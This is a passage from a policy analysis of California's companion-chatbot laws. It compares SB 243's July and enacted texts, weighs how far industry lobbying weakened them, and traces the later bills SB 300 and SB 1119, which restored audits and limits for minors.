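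There is better evidence that people could overestimate what the law does. Garcia said California had "ensured" that a companion chatbot could not talk to a child about suicide. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing such content, and that protocol may not work. Newsom made a similar mistake in his veto message on AB 1064, which said SB 243 required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. The law requires only "reasonable measures", and its rule doesn't cover all sexual conversation in text. A parent who relied on either description would expect too much. But strengthening the law, or describing it more accurately, would make more sense than giving up the protocol.

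False assurance could also affect politicians, who may feel less pressure to act once they have passed a law. Newsom's message vetoing AB 1064 gives this idea some support, because he pointed to SB 243 as his response to the harms that AB 1064 addressed. However, he also objected to AB 1064 itself, so he might have vetoed it anyway.

Less than a year after SB 243, Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 243 didn't prevent a stronger law, though it may have delayed one.

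The argument about precedent is a better reason to prefer no law, at least in principle, because a state that copied SB 243 might not strengthen it later, even if California did. States do borrow from one another's chatbot laws. AB 1064, for example, took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's law. Steyer went further, saying that a law passed in California "becomes the law of the United States".

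But even if California had rejected SB 243, other states could still have found a weak law to copy, and they would not have been guaranteed a strong one. New York already had a law that children's advocates considered more protective than SB 243. Since September 2026, states that look to California can also copy SB 1119. The advocates could not have counted on SB 1119 when they withdrew their support, so their concern about precedent was reasonable at the time, even if it now looks less serious.

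## Was the final bill watered down, and did lobbying cause it?

Steyer's complaint that pressure from tech companies had "heavily watered down" SB 243 combines two claims, that the law was weaker than the July text and that lobbying weakened it. The groups that withdrew also seem to have thought a stronger bill could have become law. Anyone can check the first claim by comparing the texts. The other two are harder to check because the September negotiations were private and no one knows what Newsom would have done with a different bill.

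### Was the law weaker?

Tech Oversight California made the most specific case that it was, in the four objections of its withdrawal letter.

The objection about audits is plainly correct, because the amendments removed the only routine outside check on whether operators followed the law. It is hard to say how much the audits would have achieved, though. The July text, which CalMatters reproduces, covers them in two sentences and does not specify how often a "regular" audit must take place, who is qualified to carry one out or what the auditor should examine. Some operators might have got by with a superficial check.

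The letter was also right that the amendments delayed the annual reports. Under the July text, operators would probably have filed the first ones during 2026, at least six months before the new start date. But the change in what operators must count may matter more than the delay. The July text would have required them to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have been direct evidence of a faulty product. The enacted law requires them to count referrals to crisis services instead. A low number of referrals could mean that few users were in distress, or that the operator failed to notice the users who were.

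The objection to the exemptions is weaker, because under their conditions the law still covers the most worrying products, such as video game chatbots that can discuss self-harm and smart speakers that behave like companions.

The remaining objection, that protections were weakened, is partly right. Most users lost the regular notices. But the July text had no rule on sexual content, so even "the lowest possible bar" was an addition. The suicide protocol arguably improved too, because it must now be aimed at preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, while the July text only required operators to address what the user said.

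Tech Oversight California was also right that operators could, at least at first, avoid the new duties towards minors by not learning users' ages. Another 2025 law, AB 1043, makes this harder from 2027, when devices and app stores will start sending apps a signal of the user's age bracket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that a developer who receives the signal is legally considered to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer willfully disregards the signal. Newsom had not yet signed AB 1043 when the group wrote its letter.

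The biggest loss was the rule against unpredictable rewards and encouraging engagement, which the letter didn't list. In its place, known minors got a reminder to take a break, and adults got nothing. The rule was also the vaguest in the bill, since much ordinary product design encourages "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A narrower version might have been easier to enforce, but the amendments deleted the rule entirely.

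### A four-hour conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old spends four hours talking to a general-purpose chatbot that is clearly labeled as AI, and mentions suicide. The operator doesn't know her age. The table shows what the July text and the enacted law would each require, and what the enacted law would require if the operator did know her age.

| | July text | Enacted law, age unknown | Enacted law, age known |
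|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and again after three hours | Probably none, since the label makes confusion unlikely | A disclosure, and a reminder after three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | None | None | After three hours |
| When she mentions suicide | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services |
| Encouraging her to keep talking | Reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule | No rule |
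| Sexual content | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct suggestions |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No |

If the operator doesn't know her age, the enacted law is clearly weaker. She still gets the referral, probably the most important protection here, but loses both notices and the rule against encouraging her to stay. If the operator does know her age, the comparison is closer. She gains the reminder to take a break and some protection from sexual content, but still loses the audits and the rule on engagement.

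An adult would always be in the same position as a user whose age is unknown. Long conversations about suicide are a problem for adults as well as teenagers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists a lawsuit over a 23-year-old in Texas who allegedly had a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT about his suicide in July 2025.

The lost notices might not have helped much. The same analysis quotes research suggesting that users often know a companion chatbot isn't a person and become attached to it anyway. If so, losing the rule on engagement mattered more than losing the notices, because that rule addressed how the chatbot behaved.

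### Did the trade groups get what they asked for?

Trade groups got some of the changes they wanted, but not the two that TechNet emphasized most.

| What trade groups objected to | Outcome in September |
|---|---|
| A definition that covers general-purpose chatbots | Kept, with new exemptions for narrower products |
| The private right of action | Kept |
| Independent audits | Removed |
| Notices to all users | Narrowed |
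| Annual reports | Counts narrowed and start delayed |

TechNet called the definition its "primary issue" with the bill in a letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis. If the industry could have dictated the amendments, it would presumably have changed the definition or left enforcement to the attorney general. It got neither change, which is good evidence that trade groups did not simply write the final bill.

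However, lobbying very probably contributed to the removal of the audits. TechNet came close to admitting this when Padilla proposed audits again in 2026. It objected that the legislature had "explicitly removed" them from SB 243 "following industry engagement" about their cost and the risk of exposing proprietary information. TechNet had some reason to exaggerate, since it was trying to persuade lawmakers that they had already settled the matter, and lobbyists like to take credit for their work. But its account fits the rest of the evidence. Industry groups had asked for the audits to be removed, and Lima-Strong reported that they praised Padilla for working with them on the bill's language.

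Lobbying probably also affected the notices. TechNet had argued that people were unlikely to mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a human. The enacted law requires operators to notify adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. This gives companies such as OpenAI and Google much of what they wanted on notices, even though the law's definition still covers their chatbots.

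The case that lobbying weakened the bill is weaker for the rule on engagement. The clearest objection on record was EFF's First Amendment argument. Companies that profit from engagement also had an obvious motive to oppose the rule, but that isn't evidence that they got it removed. The public letters don't show who asked for the smart speaker exemption either, though the companies that make the speakers probably had the strongest reason to want it.

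### The governor's office and the First Amendment

Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong, on condition of anonymity, that Padilla's side had made the amendments in consultation with Newsom's office. Padilla's remarks about working with the office support this. Neither account makes clear which changes the governor's staff wanted or whether they threatened a veto.

If Newsom's office did ask for the changes, lobbying could still have been the cause, because companies can lobby a governor as well as a legislature. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* describes a possible example from 2026, citing a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to Newsom about SB 1119 the week before it passed. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. There seems to be no similar report about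 SB 243, but a private conversation might never have become public.

The risk of a First Amendment lawsuit is a better alternative explanation for some changes. EFF and legislative staff had raised free-speech concerns, which could account for the new counts, the narrower notices and the removal of the engagement rule. Those concerns are a much weaker explanation for the removal of the audits, since an audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the rules.

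The timing of the amendments is suspicious but is weak evidence that lobbying caused them. They came after the last committee vote, so members had no committee hearing at which to ask who wanted each change. CCIA then came to support the bill, which is consistent with two explanations. Lawmakers may have made concessions to win over the industry, or they may have made the changes for the governor and CCIA may simply have preferred the result to AB 1064.

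The timing suggests that companies weren't the only influence. On August 14, three weeks before the amendments, Reuters reported that Meta's internal policy had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The amendments added SB 243's first rule on sexual content for minors. No source confirms that the report led to this rule, but public anger may have strengthened this part of the bill, even if industry pressure weakened others.

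### SB 300 and the argument for waiting

Events in 2026 give some idea of whether a stronger law was possible. Senator Steve Padilla first tried to strengthen SB 243 with SB 300, a short bill about sexual content. It would have required operators to prevent chatbots from producing explicit material for known minors, not only to take "reasonable measures", and would have covered more than visual material. Padilla argued that it wasn't "good enough" for companies to say they had made reasonable efforts.

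According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 300, arguing that lawmakers should first see how SB 243 worked in practice. They also warned that a single failure could lead to a lawsuit, however careful the operator had been. Committee staff replied that if this was true, it raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the objection, because chatbots are unpredictable enough that even a careful operator will sometimes fail, and lawmakers have to decide whether the operator should be liable when that happens.

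TechNet also asked for time in its letter on SB 1119, the much broader bill that Padilla introduced the same year. It wrote that there was "no empirical record" for judging whether SB 243 was working. This was largely true, partly because the September amendments had postponed the reports and removed the audits that would have provided such a record.

The child-safety groups had worried that a weak law would make it harder to pass a strong one, and trade groups did use SB 243 to argue against stronger bills. But the argument doesn't seem to have persuaded many legislators. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0 and SB 1119 by 39 to 0.

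SB 300 never became law. On August 30, 2026, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). This was probably not a victory for the industry, because SB 1119, which passed the next day, deletes the part of SB 243 that SB 300 would have amended. Padilla had another overlapping bill, AB 2023, shelved on the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). But the trade groups kept their preferred standard, because SB 1119 also uses "reasonable measures".

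### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their competing ballot initiatives on children and AI into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the act would require companies to use technology to estimate or check users' ages, give parents more control, and ban advertising targeted at children. It would also stop chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependence or simulated romance. The alliance was surprising because, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes, OpenAI's lobbyists had actively opposed a similar Common Sense bill in the previous session.

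Other child-safety groups disliked both the measure and OpenAI's role in writing it. Children Now, an advocacy group, said it had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. OpenAI and Common Sense halted the campaign, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119 and AB 2023.

The trade groups also preferred a bill to a ballot measure. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (April 2026) called SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction", though the coalition behind the letter opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition complained that the ballot proposals would have limited the legislature's role.

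SB 1119 restores much of what SB 243 lost, but only for children. According to the text in GovBuddy, operators must determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. They must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Under these rules, the four-hour conversation in the example should end after an hour.

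When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets an operator either notify a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's description suggests, which was that operators have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. Operators must separately notify a parent, if practicable, when they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

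The start dates also seem to leave a gap in the first half of 2027, because SB 243's duties towards known minors end before most of the replacements begin. During that time, operators may not have to give known minors the reminder every three hours or follow SB 243's rule on sexual content.

SB 1119 also brings back independent audits, in much more detail than the July text. Operators need a first audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release a chatbot, whichever is later, and usually another every two years. They must publish a summary of the results. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

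The bill weakened in some ways between June and August 2026. The June version required annual audits and did not exempt smaller companies. The American Innovators Network had complained about the cost to startups. The June version also let families seek punitive damages, while the final law limits them to actual damages and requires "serious emotional distress" for emotional harm. Gizmodo reports that amendments made three days before the final vote narrowed families' ability to sue, but that Altman's role in them, if any, was unclear. Other changes strengthened the bill. For example, the ban on expressing romantic interest was new, and push notifications would now be off by default at all hours.

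Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had both withdrawn their support for SB 243, supported SB 1119. So did the Transparency Coalition, which had not withdrawn its support for the earlier bill. In July 2026, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber still opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it, and none of them appears to have announced a new position after the August changes. OpenAI broke with them, and on August 31 O'Leary listed independent audits among the requirements that the company "strongly" supported.

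### Could the 2025 law have been stronger?

Newsom's signature on SB 1119 and OpenAI's support show that he wasn't opposed to audits in principle and that at least one leading company could accept them. This makes it harder to argue that SB 243 had to lose its audits entirely. Lawmakers might have delayed them or exempted smaller companies, as they did a year later.

But the politics had changed. In November 2025, lawyers announced new lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand better safeguards, including independent audits. Newsom had also promised a further bill when he vetoed AB 1064. The ballot campaign gave companies a reason to negotiate, since voters might otherwise have approved rules that the legislature could not easily change. Before SB 1119 reached a vote, the campaign had also publicly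 committed OpenAI to audits.

These changes make it risky to assume that Newsom would have signed SB 1119, or even the July text, in 2025, but they don't rule out every stronger version of SB 243. Garcia's lawsuit and Adam Raine's death were already public when lawmakers wrote the September amendments, and the bill had included audits since January and lost few votes over them. A version with delayed audits for large companies probably had a reasonable chance, although there is no sign that anyone proposed one.

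There is much less reason to think lawmakers could have kept the July text's protections for adults. Even in 2026, when public pressure was much higher and OpenAI supported them, they did not restore the regular notices or the rule on engagement for adult users.
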